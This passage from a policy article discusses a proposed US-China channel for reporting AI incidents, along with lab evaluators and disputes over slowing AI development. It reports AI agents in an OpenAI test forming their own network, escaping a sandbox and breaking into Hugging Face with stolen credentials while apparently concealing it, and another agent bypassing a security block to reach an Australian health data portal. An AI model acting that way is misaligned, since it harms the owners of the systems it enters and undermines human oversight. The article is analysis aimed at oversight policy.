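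It isn't clear that Beijing would have received a notice. VOA asked several specialists what might trigger one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in probably does not qualify. Bessent's test was whether an incident threatened national security, and American officials could have argued that either way. On the scale above, the break-in was at level 2. It would have moved to level 3 if the stolen credentials had given access to the accounts of Chinese developers, who also use the platform.

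Liu's three questions would have been hard to answer even with all the evidence. The agents set up their own network for working together before they attacked. Officials might call that dangerous autonomy, or only a warning sign. Officials might also record an incident when the agents left the sandbox, or wait until one entered Hugging Face. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. This break-in fits neither category well, because OpenAI did not intend it but the agents acted as if they had something to hide.

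To exchange such a notice, Triolo says, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the messages. China is closer to this in one respect, because its companies must already report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. In China, the message might go to the CAC or the national computer emergency response centre, but Beijing has not publicly named a contact.

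An earlier intrusion shows that a hotline between governments depends on companies knowing what their agents have done. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data in June 2026 got past a security block and into a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI did not notice the anomaly until a review in August, and it emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September.

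If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's servers and received no explanation for almost three months. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Chinese officials would have had reason to be suspicious. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that foreign actors could use AI for "large-scale espionage", Mint reports.

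### Evaluators inside laboratories and the pace of AI

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a different remedy on 12 September 2026. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI laboratories, companies to coordinate on slowing frontier model development when safeguards fall behind, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

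In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao describes outside evaluators who would have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. They could test whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds, and further checks would begin if it had. China's rules give outsiders no comparable role.

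Evaluators with that access might have caught the Hugging Face attack days earlier. They could have read the agents' messages during the test, and would have had less reason than OpenAI's managers to hope for an innocent explanation. But the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, so the evaluators would have had to find the relevant ones. They would also have needed permission to tell the government. Amodei's proposal would help officials learn of an incident quickly, the incident channel would let them warn the other country, and Liu's definitions would help that country understand the warning.

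Beijing rejected Amodei's call to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that an editorial in the state newspaper *China Daily* called American AI executives' support for the call a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The editorial compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

This objection has some force. Amodei combined his plea for safety with support for tighter chip controls on China and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the output of American models. A country in second place would be accepting a general slowdown and a greater disadvantage at the same time. The objection is much weaker against evaluators, because China could place its own evaluators in its laboratories without asking Washington, and they would slow development only when they found a problem.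 CNA reports that China has not proposed this and instead relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

Chinese officials accept stronger safeguards. A day after criticising American "fearmongering", Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on countries to strengthen safeguards promptly to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Li Mingjie of Concordia AI told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese policymakers tend to see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine. That view fits Ding Xuexiang's comparison of safety to a car's brakes.

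Regulators in Beijing have been willing to hold back products. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed launching chatbots until the rules on generative AI were in force. But a ban on product launches would not stop an agent from escaping during internal testing, as one did in July.

Gao Wen, the scientist who co-wrote the 2021 paper on self-improving machines, took a similar position at a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026. He said that development comes first and that fear of losing control is no reason to restrict it. According to the Russian news site SIA (2026), he would limit only systems that could go beyond their design parameters or change their own goals. But developers may not discover such behaviour until they have built the system, so a rule that targets it needs good tests during training, which Amodei's evaluators would provide.

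Chinese opinion on AI risk varies. In mid-November the party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, the article did not call for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's view more than a change of policy.

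Washington has not accepted a slowdown either. Trump publicly rejected Amodei's appeal and said the United States must keep its lead. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged officials to discuss pacing in the September dialogue, but the published results do not mention it.

### Whether a narrow channel can last

Sceptics doubt that rivals this close in AI capability can cooperate for long. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, argues that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

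Each government has also kept giving the other reasons for distrust. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training one model on the output of another). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

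These disputes directly affect an incident channel, because an honest notice may reveal what a model can do, how a company secures it and which systems are vulnerable. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials see the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Officials in Beijing can draw the same conclusion and keep their messages vague. Triolo says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

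The agencies behind the channel are weak as well. On 4 October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to assess AI's risks and opportunities. It is expected to review systems for reporting AI incidents, but VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* says it has no regulatory power. Days after the task force was created, the Chinese party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that repeated Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response but left standards, enforcement and company duties to government agencies.

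CICIR's president, Fu Xiaoqiang, wrote in the Central Party School's newspaper on 26 November that "technology runs ahead and institutions behind", according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) ("National Security"). He proposed a national network that would use AI to combine information from different agencies and detect threats in real time. Such a network might help China notice a runaway foreign AI agent and report it through the channel. But Fu also accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals, and wanted China to depend less on foreign technology.

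Earlier communication lines between Washington and Beijing have been unreliable. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that an alert system is feasible but that it is uncertain whether it would be used effectively. He also noted that the plan leaves out private companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident.

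The best argument for the channel is that it requires very little. Sun Chenghao told the same newspaper that it does not require strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, because both wanted to prevent an accidental war, and they went on competing for decades. The comparison is imperfect, because a missile launch is much easier to identify than a misbehaving AI agent, but in both cases a quick explanation can prevent a serious mistake.

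Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019. According to a CISS collection of June 2026, each side has also published three reports on AI terms. The official delegations could start from the definitions in these reports, though a common vocabulary takes time, since each side published its own. Xiao Qian (2026), CISS's deputy director, argues in *Foreign Policy* that continued dialogue can't end the rivalry but can build technical confidence and keep competition from turning into a crisis.

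The channel has survived its first political test. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen despite the accusations of copying and the new chip rules. That is only modest evidence that the channel would work when needed, because talking about guardrails is easy, whereas a real notice would require one government to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Officials could prepare by rehearsing the Hugging Face case with the countries' roles reversed. In the exercise, a Chinese company's agents would break into an American platform, and officials would measure how many days passed before anyone in Washington received a message.
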